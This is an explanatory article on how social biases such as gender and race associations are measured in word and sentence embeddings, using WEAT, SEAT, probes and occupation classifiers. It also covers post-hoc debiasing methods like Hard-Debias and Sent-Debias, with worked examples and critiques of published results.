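# Social Bias in Pretrained Sentence Encoders and Contrastive Debiasing of Their Embeddings Without Retraining

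## What a sentence encoder is and what it means for its output to be biased

A sentence encoder is a trained model that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the sentence's embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so that a computer can search, sort or classify text by doing arithmetic. Encoders learn from large amounts of human writing, and they pick up its social associations along with its grammar and facts. For instance, the embedding of a sentence about a man may be closer to the embeddings of sentences about careers than the embedding of the same sentence about a woman is. Since 2016, researchers have tried to measure and remove such associations, often by altering the vectors without changing the model. Much of the disagreement in the field is about whether altered vectors lead to fairer decisions.

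### From a sentence to a vector

Most early work on debiasing sentence embeddings used BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of them. Each token becomes a vector that passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version and 24 in the large one. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to its left and right. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The last layer outputs one vector per token, with 768 numbers in the base version (110 million parameters) and 1,024 in the large version (340 million).

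Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding words. Nobody labelled the text for gender or race, but if "nurse" occurs more often near "she" than near "he", a model that has learned this imbalance predicts the masked pronoun better, so training rewards learning it.

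The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

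BERT produces one vector per token, and the two common ways to get a single vector for the sentence are to take the final vector of the CLS token or to average the final vectors of all tokens. Neither works very well on the original BERT. A second training task, judging whether one passage follows another, had shaped the CLS vector, and Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested both methods on seven datasets of sentence pairs rated for similarity, using the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. The CLS vector scored 29.19 on average and the mean of the token vectors 54.81, both worse than averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding with one fixed vector per word (61.32). After further training on labelled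 sentence pairs, BERT scored 74.89.

This matters because much bias research relies on cosine similarities between raw BERT vectors. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They used the CLS vector as BERT's sentence embedding, but suspected that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for encoders of this kind.

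A developer adds a classifier to make decisions from embeddings. The simplest classifier is a table of weights with one row per class, where each row is as long as the embedding. The dot product of a row with the embedding gives that class a score, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative on top of BERT-base needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. If the developer trains only those weights, the encoder is frozen, and its embeddings can be computed once and reused. If the training also adjusts the encoder's 110 million parameters, the encoder is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is usually somewhat more accurate, but the difference can be small. On a task of marking names in text, Devlin and colleagues scored 96.4 with a fine-tuned BERT-base and 96.1 with a larger classifier on frozen vectors from its top four layers.

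### What counts as bias

In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias as differences in how social groups are treated, or in how they fare, that result from long-standing inequalities of power between them. The definition covers both allocational harm, which is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities such as credit or jobs, and representational harm, which is the demeaning or unfavourable portrayal of a group, for example in search results. The survey *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted 146 papers on bias in language processing by these categories and found that 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only 4 proposed a technique that addressed them.

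Researchers who study encoders mostly use "bias" in one of two narrower senses. The first is an association in the vectors between a group and a trait, such as between men and careers. The second is unequal treatment of groups by a system that uses the vectors for some task. Researchers measure the two in different ways.

An intrinsic measure tests the embeddings or the language model itself, without applying them to a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, in which one takes lists of male, female, career and family words and checks whether the male words have a higher average cosine similarity to the career words than the female words do.

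Extrinsic measures assess bias in the decisions of a finished system. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Their simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would have drawn from a pool even more male than the data. The experiment did not include BERT, but the biographies have since become a common test for encoders.

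Extrinsic measures take more time and computing than intrinsic ones, but they are easier to interpret and closer to real harm (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022, *MABEL*). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of models built on word embeddings, in English and Spanish, and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, so intrinsic measures may not be a dependable substitute for extrinsic ones.

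A probe instead tests whether a person's group can be predicted from an embedding at all. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) fed the same set of biographies to frozen encoders and trained probes to predict each person's gender from the vectors at every layer. They scored the probes on accuracy and on how little data the probes needed. They also compared each encoder with a copy that had random weights, because ordinary probes can do deceptively well on random vectors. In every encoder they tested, gender was easiest to recover at the final layer, the layer most users take their embeddings from.

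Recovering gender from an embedding with a probe does not prove unfairness. An embedding of "she is a doctor" must carry gender information to preserve the sentence's full meaning, and a classifier built on the embedding may or may not use that information. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned three encoders to predict occupations, the gender information in the final layers fell steeply. They suggest that much of the bias in such systems may be in the added classifier, which a correction to the encoder's output would not directly change.

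### Counterfactual pairs and the subtraction of a direction

When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies to hide each person's gender, the gap between men and women narrowed but did not close. On a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, a classifier could still predict gender from the remaining words with 65.5% accuracy. A neural network, which gave heavy weight to words such as "women", "husband" and "mother", reached 68.2%. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would leave little text, so researchers have turned to finding the group information in the vectors, mainly by using counterfactual pairs.

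A counterfactual pair is a sentence and a copy of it in which the words that mark a social group, called sensitive attribute words, are replaced with those of another group. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He is good at playing his basketball", which becomes "She is good at playing her basketball". Only the sensitive attribute words "he" and "his" change, so any difference between the two embeddings must come from the swap. The same procedure works for more than two groups, for example by swapping among "synagogue", "church" and "mosque".

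Pairs of this kind can also test a finished system. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles in their test biographies and removed the first names, the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of people, depending on the type of classifier. They cautioned that the swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, not what would happen to a person of the other gender, whose biography would probably differ in many other ways.

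The simplest way to debias with a counterfactual pair is to find the direction in which its two embeddings differ and remove it. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per sentence, giving the "he" sentence the embedding (7, 1) and the "she" sentence (1, −7). The difference between them is (6, 8). Dividing it by its length, 10, gives a vector of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8), which can serve as the gender direction.

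The dot product of an embedding with v measures how far the embedding extends along v. For the "he" sentence it is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. The projection onto v is v multiplied by that number, here (3, 4), and subtracting it from the embedding leaves (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3). For the "she" sentence the dot product is 0.6 − 5.6 = −5, the projection is (−3, −4), and the subtraction again leaves (4, −3). The two embeddings, whose cosine similarity was 0, are now identical.

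A third sentence, about careers, has the embedding (10, 5). Before the subtraction, its cosine similarity is 0.95 to the "he" sentence and −0.32 to the "she" sentence, a strong association of men with careers. Its projection onto v is (6, 8), and subtracting that leaves (4, −3). This removes the association, because the "he" and "she" sentences now have the same embedding.

The subtraction also made all three sentences indistinguishable. This is partly because the example has only two dimensions, whereas removing one direction from BERT-base's 768 leaves 767. But even with more dimensions, the subtraction removes whatever else the encoder had stored along v. The example also makes debiasing look easier than it is, because a direction computed from one pair fits that pair exactly, while other pairs differ in somewhat different directions. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang,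 Li and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated several directions at once from many pairs and subtracted the projection onto each. All such methods assume that group information lies along a few straight lines. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption with their fair filter, a small neural network that takes in an embedding and outputs a debiased one.

### Why correct the output

Post-hoc debiasing means changing an encoder's embeddings after it has been trained, without retraining it. Gallegos and colleagues use "debiased" to mean only that someone has applied such a technique, whether or not it worked. The usual argument for post-hoc debiasing is that retraining takes too much time and hardware. Liang and colleagues observe that one machine can retrain a set of word vectors within a few hours, whereas encoders like BERT take hundreds of machines several weeks, which makes it impractical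 to retrain them every time somebody discovers a new bias. Their figure looks high for BERT itself, since Devlin and colleagues report four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips for the base model and on 64 for the large one, but that is still far more computing than most users of an encoder would do. Post-hoc debiasing also doesn't require access to the original training text.

A small company often has to use a ready-made encoder as is. If the provider offers the encoder only through an interface, the customer sends in text and gets back a vector, which it can modify however it likes, but it cannot change the encoder's parameters. Post-hoc debiasing needs that vector, and many interfaces to chat models return only text. For this reason, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), which compared ten frontier models through their interfaces, left out intrinsic benchmarks.

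Debiasing an encoder after pretraining is convenient but may achieve less than debiasing it during pretraining. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared versions of BERT-large trained on text with gendered terms replaced. Their measure of gender information in the final layer fell from 23.08 to 11.98 when pretraining used the altered text, but only to 20.34 when just the additional training afterwards used it. Both procedures change the encoder's parameters, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about filters applied to a frozen encoder's output.

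BERT is now mainly a historical test bed. Researchers keep using it because they can easily compare their results with a long series of published ones, but newer models, trained specifically so that cosine similarity tracks meaning, are widely used for search and for retrieving the documents that chatbots draw on. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar included one of these models, Jina Embeddings, and found the same concentration of gender information in its final layer. Because each encoder arranges its vectors differently, a correction worked out for BERT can't be applied unchanged to such a model, and someone has to estimate the directions or train the filter again.

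## Removing gender from word vectors, and why sentences stayed biased (2016–2019)

Researchers first subtracted a gender direction from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a public set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Differences between such vectors often match relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to …". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

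To find out how common such results were, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he" and had ten US crowd workers judge each one. At least half the workers rated 29 of them as stereotyped, such as "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry", and 72 as appropriate, such as "she is to queen as he is to king".

Counting words would not have revealed these associations. "Male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", probably because writers tend to leave the expected case unsaid. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female words, because it reflects all the contexts where the word occurs.

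### Hard-Debias

The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, which later papers call Hard-Debias, has three steps.

The first step was to find the gender direction. A single pair of words is unreliable because words can have other meanings ("man", for example, can also be a verb or an exclamation), so they used ten defining pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They computed the difference within each pair and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation. They scaled it to length 1 and used it as the gender direction g.

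The next step, neutralise, applies to every word that should have no gender. It subtracts the word's projection onto g and rescales the result to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Neutralising "babysit" does not make it equally similar to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in directions other than g. The last step, equalise, therefore gives both words of such a pair the same vector outside g and places them at equal distances on either side of it. If μ is the average of the two vectors and ν = μ − (μ · g) g is the part of that average outside g, then

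grandmother_new = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

grandfather_new = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Suppose each vector has three numbers and g is (1, 0, 0). Let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "babysit" (0.8, 0.6, 0). "Babysit" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "grandmother" and 0.36 to "grandfather". Neutralising turns "babysit" into (0, 1, 0). The average of the other two vectors is (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), so ν is (0, 0.7, 0.4), and equalising turns them into (0.59, 0.7, 0.4) and (−0.59, 0.7, 0.4). "Babysit" now has a similarity of 0.7 to both.

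Equalising also removes some useful distinctions. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, so a language model should assign the two phrases different probabilities. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that balances removing bias against preserving the original similarities between words, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

The method also requires deciding which words are neutral. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from 26,377 common ones, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary. They treated all other words as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective. The classifier's F-score, which combines the share of gender-specific words it found with the share of its picks that were right, was only 0.63 out of 1.

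Hard-Debias worked well by its own measures. The share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to …" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". The vectors remained about as useful as before. They still scored 57.0 on a standard analogy test, and their scores on two word-similarity tests changed by at most 0.4 points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, an association between two gender-neutral words that comes from gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. After Hard-Debias, "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball", and "infielder" moved up. This was only one encouraging example. They had no ground truth for how much of the similarity between two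 gender-neutral words is due to gender, and they did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) developed a more general measure of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as women and family. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction time.

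A WEAT needs two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. The test of gender and careers uses these:

- Male names: Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul, Steve
- Female names: Amy, Ann, Diana, Donna, Joan, Kate, Lisa, Sarah
- Career words: business, career, corporation, executive, management, office, professional, salary
- Family words: children, cousins, family, home, marriage, parents, relatives, wedding

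Each name's score is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The effect size is the difference between the average male and average female scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It ranges from −2 to 2.

On GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, the career test gave an effect size of 1.81. Two further tests compared male words such as "brother" with female words such as "sister". The male words were more associated with mathematics than with the arts (1.06) and with science than with the arts (1.24). The corresponding effect sizes for people were 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47, but Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing them directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. They also found large, significant effects with word2vec vectors.

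Other tests compare how strongly two sets of words are associated with pleasant words ("love", "peace") and unpleasant ones ("abuse", "murder"). When May and colleagues ran these tests on GloVe vectors, flowers had more pleasant associations than insects (effect size 1.50), and European American names had more pleasant associations than African American names (1.41). Caliskan and colleagues describe how the bias against African American names could do harm, since a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would give a review a lower score if a character had such a name.

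Not all of these associations are prejudice. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in US labour statistics. A WEAT score can't distinguish a stereotype from an accurate reflection of an unequal labour market, and whether such a reflection is harmful depends on how the vectors are used.

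WEAT scores also depend on the choice of words. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that if each target set contains only one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. For example, "door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". They also showed that a word with no gender bias in the training text can get a non-zero score if one attribute word is more frequent than the other. The original tests use longer lists, and pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent, so these problems are probably less serious for the gender tests than for those with pleasant and unpleasant words.

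### Gender in words with a zero projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) accepted that Hard-Debias perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words, but doubted that this removes gender. They tested the debiased word2vec vectors and GN-GloVe. Zhao and colleagues had trained the GN-GloVe vectors from scratch in 2018 to put most of the gender information in the last number of each vector, which users could then drop.

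They first removed the words that each method lists as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". They then labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection onto the difference between the original vectors for "he" and "she", and ran several experiments to test whether those labels could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

In one test, they took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 1,000 vectors into two groups by distance, without using the gender labels. In another, they took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier to predict gender from the vectors of 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. They also correlated each word's original bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that had been male, both for the whole vocabulary and for a list of professions.

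| Experiment | Word2vec, original | After Hard-Debias | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two rows. The clustering put about one of the 1,000 words in the wrong group before Hard-Debias and about 75 after.

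Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three WEATs on gender, using names instead of words such as "girl" and "brother" because the debiasing methods deal explicitly with those words. All three associations were still significant after Hard-Debias, with p-values of 0 (to the precision given), 0.00016 and 0.047. The p-value is the probability that randomly reshuffling the target words would produce an association at least as strong. They did not report effect sizes, so the results don't show how much the associations had weakened.

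Their explanation is that most pairs of words remain about as similar as they were before debiasing. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the product of their components along the gender direction g plus the dot product of their remaining parts. Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured an average absolute component of 0.08 for 327 occupation words. For two occupations with components of that size, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. Removing this contribution can matter for a pair with little else in common, such as "receptionist" and "softball", but it hardly affects "nurse" and "receptionist", which are similar in many other ways.

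After debiasing, "nurse" is equally similar to "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Anyone who knows these words lean female can infer that "nurse" does too. Gonen and Goldberg argue that this kind of inference is the more realistic danger. A program that screens CVs is more likely to learn a pattern from some female-associated words and extend it to others than to rely on the word "she".

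Some of what they recovered is arguably not bias. The most female words in their experiment included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Hard-Debias had treated these words as neutral, but their meaning links them to women, and a good set of vectors should probably keep them together. The result for professions is harder to explain this way. It also shows the largest drop in correlation after Hard-Debias, though much of the correlation remained.

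Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for both the success and the failure. They prove that, for word2vec and GloVe, subtracting the projection can be equivalent to training on a text in which every other word is associated equally with both members of each defining pair. The proof requires that the vectors reproduce the text's word statistics exactly, that they have not been rescaled to length 1 beforehand, and that the subtraction covers every direction spanned by the defining pairs. Hard-Debias, as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it, does not meet the last two conditions. Even when all three hold, the guarantee covers only the defining pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why the clusters remain.

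Removing more directions would make gender harder to recover, but it could also remove more meaning. *OSCaR* (2020) points out that projection may leave bias behind and also weaken the legitimate link between "pregnant" and "mother", which a program might need to work out who a pronoun refers to. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes one more direction before applying Hard-Debias, which lowered the clustering accuracy further while largely preserving performance on standard tests.

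In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) instead continued training the vectors against a second network, which was trained to predict each word's gender projection from its vector. Clustering accuracy fell from 99.4% to 66%, compared with 88.9% after simple projection. However, the vectors covered only 1,312 words, all from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, and the method requires the original training text, which post-hoc debiasing is meant to work without. Later methods address the same problem by aiming to make an attribute unrecoverable by any classifier.

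### From words to sentences

Hard-Debias edits a table with one vector per word. Word2vec users read their vectors directly from this table, so the correction stays in place. BERT also starts with a table of token vectors, but its layers then adjust each vector to its context. Even if "doctor" started with a perfectly neutral vector, it would end up with different vectors in "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". One could apply the correction to BERT's output vectors instead, but the encoder produces a new vector for every context, so there is no finite table to correct in advance.

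Cheng and colleagues argue that a sentence embedding can be biased even if every word in the sentence is unbiased, because the training text combines words in unbalanced ways. For example, after De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from biographies, a classifier could still predict gender from the remaining words.

The same thing can happen without any self-attention. Suppose a sentence embedding is the average of neutralised word vectors. Each word has a zero projection onto g, so the average does too, and the sentence is unbiased by the standard of Hard-Debias. But if several of the words lean towards the female cluster in other directions, averaging preserves the lean they share while their unrelated differences partly cancel out. The gender of the sentence may then be easier to recover than that of any single word.

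A more practical obstacle is that Hard-Debias depends on lists. People can go through a finite vocabulary and mark "grandmother" as gendered and "babysit" as neutral. But the number of possible sentences is unlimited, as Liang and colleagues note, and nobody can list all those that should keep their gender, such as "she gave birth to me", or all the pairs to equalise. Their method, Sent-Debias, therefore leaves out the equalising step and neutralises every sentence.

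### The comparison with averaged word vectors

Liang and colleagues also tested whether debiasing the words would be enough. They used the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to debias word vectors from FastText, another fixed word embedding, and from BERT, then averaged each set of vectors into sentence embeddings. They scored both on six sentence versions of the gender WEATs, which place the words in short templates such as "This is Amy", and averaged the absolute effect sizes. BERT's ordinary sentence embedding, with no debiasing, scored 0.354. The debiased averages were further from zero, at 0.565 for FastText and 0.861 for BERT.

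Liang and colleagues concluded that debiasing words alone is not sufficient. A year later, Cheng and colleagues reprinted the figures as confirmation of a stronger claim, that word-level methods "cannot reduce sentence-level social bias".

Neither paper reports a score for the same averages without debiasing, so the figures do not support the stronger claim. An untreated FastText score of 1.2 would mean that word-level debiasing cut the measured bias by more than half, while a score of 0.4 would mean that debiasing increased it.

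The nearest substitute for the missing number comes from May and colleagues, who tested averaged GloVe vectors without debiasing. These scored 1.74 on the sentence version of the career test with names, about three times the 0.565 of the debiased FastText average. Their associations on the mathematics and science tests were also highly significant. The comparison is inexact because the word vectors differ and 1.74 comes from a single test, while 0.565 is the average of six. Still, it suggests that averaged word vectors score high without debiasing, and that word-level debiasing may well have reduced the bias in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

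The comparison with BERT's 0.354 also mixes the effect of debiasing with the effect of how sentence vectors are formed. BERT's score comes from an embedding based on the CLS token, while the two debiased embeddings are averages over words. This difference could matter a lot. On the harmless association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, May and colleagues measured 1.56 for averaged GloVe vectors but only 0.62 for the CLS vector of BERT-large. BERT presumably learned this association from its training text too, so its low scores on the gender tests may partly reflect the test's poor ability to detect any association in CLS vectors.

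We can also learn little from the FastText result about how words combine. The averages for "Amy is here" and "John is here" differ only because the vectors for "Amy" and "John" differ. Any association that Hard-Debias leaves between names and careers therefore carries over into the sentence, and Gonen and Goldberg had already found that it leaves a significant one. Incomplete debiasing of the words might explain the score of 0.565 without any further source of bias in the sentence. Separating the two would require running the six tests on the same averages before and after debiasing, and then on sentences in which more than one word varies.

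## Measuring bias in whole sentences: the Sentence Encoder Association Test (2019)

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) adapts WEAT, which compares word vectors, to encoders that produce one vector per sentence. May and colleagues put each word of a WEAT into several short, deliberately bland sentences, so that the score reflects what the encoder associates with the word itself rather than with the contexts where the word often occurred in the training text. The name "Adam", for example, goes into eight sentences, such as "This is Adam" and "The person's name is Adam". Nouns such as "abuse" also appear in the plural, as in "These are abuses".

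English has no common single word for African Americans as a group, so the word test relies on first names. Sentences can include phrases, so May and colleagues could also refer to the group directly. They made second versions of several tests, replacing names with group terms or group terms with names. The tests with names produced significant associations more often.

### The score and its significance

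A SEAT compares two sets of target sentences, X and Y (for instance about men and women), with two sets of attribute sentences, A and B (for instance about careers and families). As in WEAT, each target sentence w gets an association score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations:

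d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose two sentences about men score 0.10 and 0.06, and two about women score −0.02 and 0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.045, so the effect size is (0.08 − 0)/0.045, or about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of scores. May and colleagues, like Caliskan and colleagues, divide by one less than that number, which gives an effect size of 1.55. The two versions hardly differ for sets of realistic size.

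A large effect can still be a coincidence, so SEAT adds a permutation test. It pools the target sentences, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and subtracts the second group's total score from the first's. The p-value is the share of splits, counting the real one, whose difference is at least as large as the real difference. Four sentences can be split in six ways, and here the differences are 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real difference is 0.16, which no other split reaches, so the p-value is 1/6. That is the lowest p-value possible with four target sentences, so a test that small can never be significant.

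Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits. When there were more than 100,000, May and colleagues drew 99,999 at random and counted the real split as one more, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.00001. They called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.01. They also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives across many tests. It sets a much stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for each larger one.

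The p-value counts only associations in the expected direction. An encoder that strongly associated women with careers would get a p-value near 1.

The test also treats each sentence as a separate observation. Eight templates turn eight names into 64 sentences, but "This is Amy" and "Amy is here" are hardly independent evidence about women's names. Shuffling sentences instead of names therefore makes significance easier to reach. This probably helps explain why May and colleagues' sentence tests gave more significant associations than their word tests, even though the effects were smaller.

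### Seven encoders, and two new tests

May and colleagues tested six trained encoders, with averaged GloVe vectors as a baseline. InferSent and GenSen are recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) they tested averages vectors for words and word pairs, then passes the average through another network. ELMo combines two language models that process the text in opposite directions. The other two encoders were OpenAI's first GPT model and the large version of BERT. May and colleagues ran Caliskan and colleagues' tests on all seven and added two of their own.

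One new test concerns the "angry Black woman" stereotype, which portrays Black women as loud, angry and imposing. The stereotype contradicts common associations with women in general, which suggests that people tacitly use "women" to mean white women. Separate measures of racism and sexism could therefore miss it. The test compares 15 first names typical of white women (such as Allison and Emily) with 15 typical of Black women (such as Aisha and Latoya). The attributes are 18 traits from the stereotype, such as "shrill", "hostile" and "domineering", and 18 rough opposites, such as "quiet", "kind" and "submissive".

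The other concerns a double bind that women face at work. In a 2004 experiment by Heilman and colleagues, people judged women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job less likable than equally successful men. When the success was uncertain, they judged the women less competent. To test for the likability bias, May and colleagues compared sentences such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills" with "The engineer is likable" and "The engineer is abrasive". To test for the competence bias, they used sentences such as "Amy is an engineer". As a control, they put the same names and adjectives into the plain templates.

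The table gives the effect sizes for the sentence versions. Positive numbers match the stereotype (or, in the first row, the harmless association of flowers with pleasantness). Bold marks results significant after the correction, and † marks those significant only before it. The table omits ELMo because a coding error, described below, spoiled that encoder's scores.

| Test | GloVe average | InferSent | GenSen | USE | GPT | BERT-large |
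|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | **1.56** | **1.65** | **1.22** | **1.38** | **0.81** | **0.62** |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | **0.52** | **1.07** | **0.97** | 0.32† | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career | **1.74** | **1.69** | **1.63** | **0.83** | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "Angry Black woman" | **0.62** | **0.98** | **1.05** | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
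| Competence, plain templates | **0.79** | 0.57† | **0.83** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence, engineer sentences | 0.84 | 1.42† | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.17† |
| Likability, plain templates | 0.69† | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Likability, engineer sentences | 0.51 | 1.33† | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The GloVe average, InferSent and GenSen show the race, career and "angry Black woman" associations clearly. GPT and BERT show none of them. For the double bind, only the plain competence test remained significant after the correction. That is evidence of a general association between women and incompetence, not of a penalty tied to a male job. The engineer sentences sometimes gave larger effects, but there were only eight per gender, so even an effect size of 1.42 was not significant.

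The word lists also allow other explanations. The "incompetent" list contains "gentle" and "timid", and the "competent" list contains "tough" and "bold", so an encoder that merely associates women with gentleness would get a positive score. Similarly, the "angry Black woman" test contrasts traits such as "abusive" and "mean" with traits such as "pleasant" and "nice". The three encoders with a significant result on this test also associated African American names in general with unpleasant words. Because both sets of names in the test are women's, it cannot separate a stereotype about Black women from a general bias against Black names. A comparison with Black men's names would help distinguish the two.

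### Odd results and a coding error

Some results made May and colleagues doubt the test itself. The gender tests on mathematics and on science have word lists of the same size and should give similar results. Both gave the minimum p-value of 0.00001 when sentences were encoded by averaging GloVe word vectors. But for BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and for GPT they were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

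ELMo's results looked even stranger. Three of the race tests use successively smaller word lists, so the evidence should weaken and the p-values rise. ELMo's p-values instead fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), which reran SEAT and several related tests, found that the original code had retrieved ELMo's character embeddings instead of its token embeddings. After the correction, the effect for flowers and insects rose from 0.42 to 1.18. A later study had reused the code and contained the same mistake. The error probably explains ELMo's strange p-values, but not those of GPT and BERT.

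Wording also strongly affects the results. In the competence test, BERT scored −0.81 when the names and adjectives stood alone, 0.39 in the plain templates and 1.17 in the engineer sentences. The choice of version therefore determines whether BERT appears to associate competence with women or with men.

May and colleagues suggest two explanations. The templates may be less neutral than they look, because some appear more often than others in ordinary text and they may interact with the inserted word. Alternatively, cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these encoders, in which case SEAT scores might not reflect bias in applications. Later studies tested directly whether they do.

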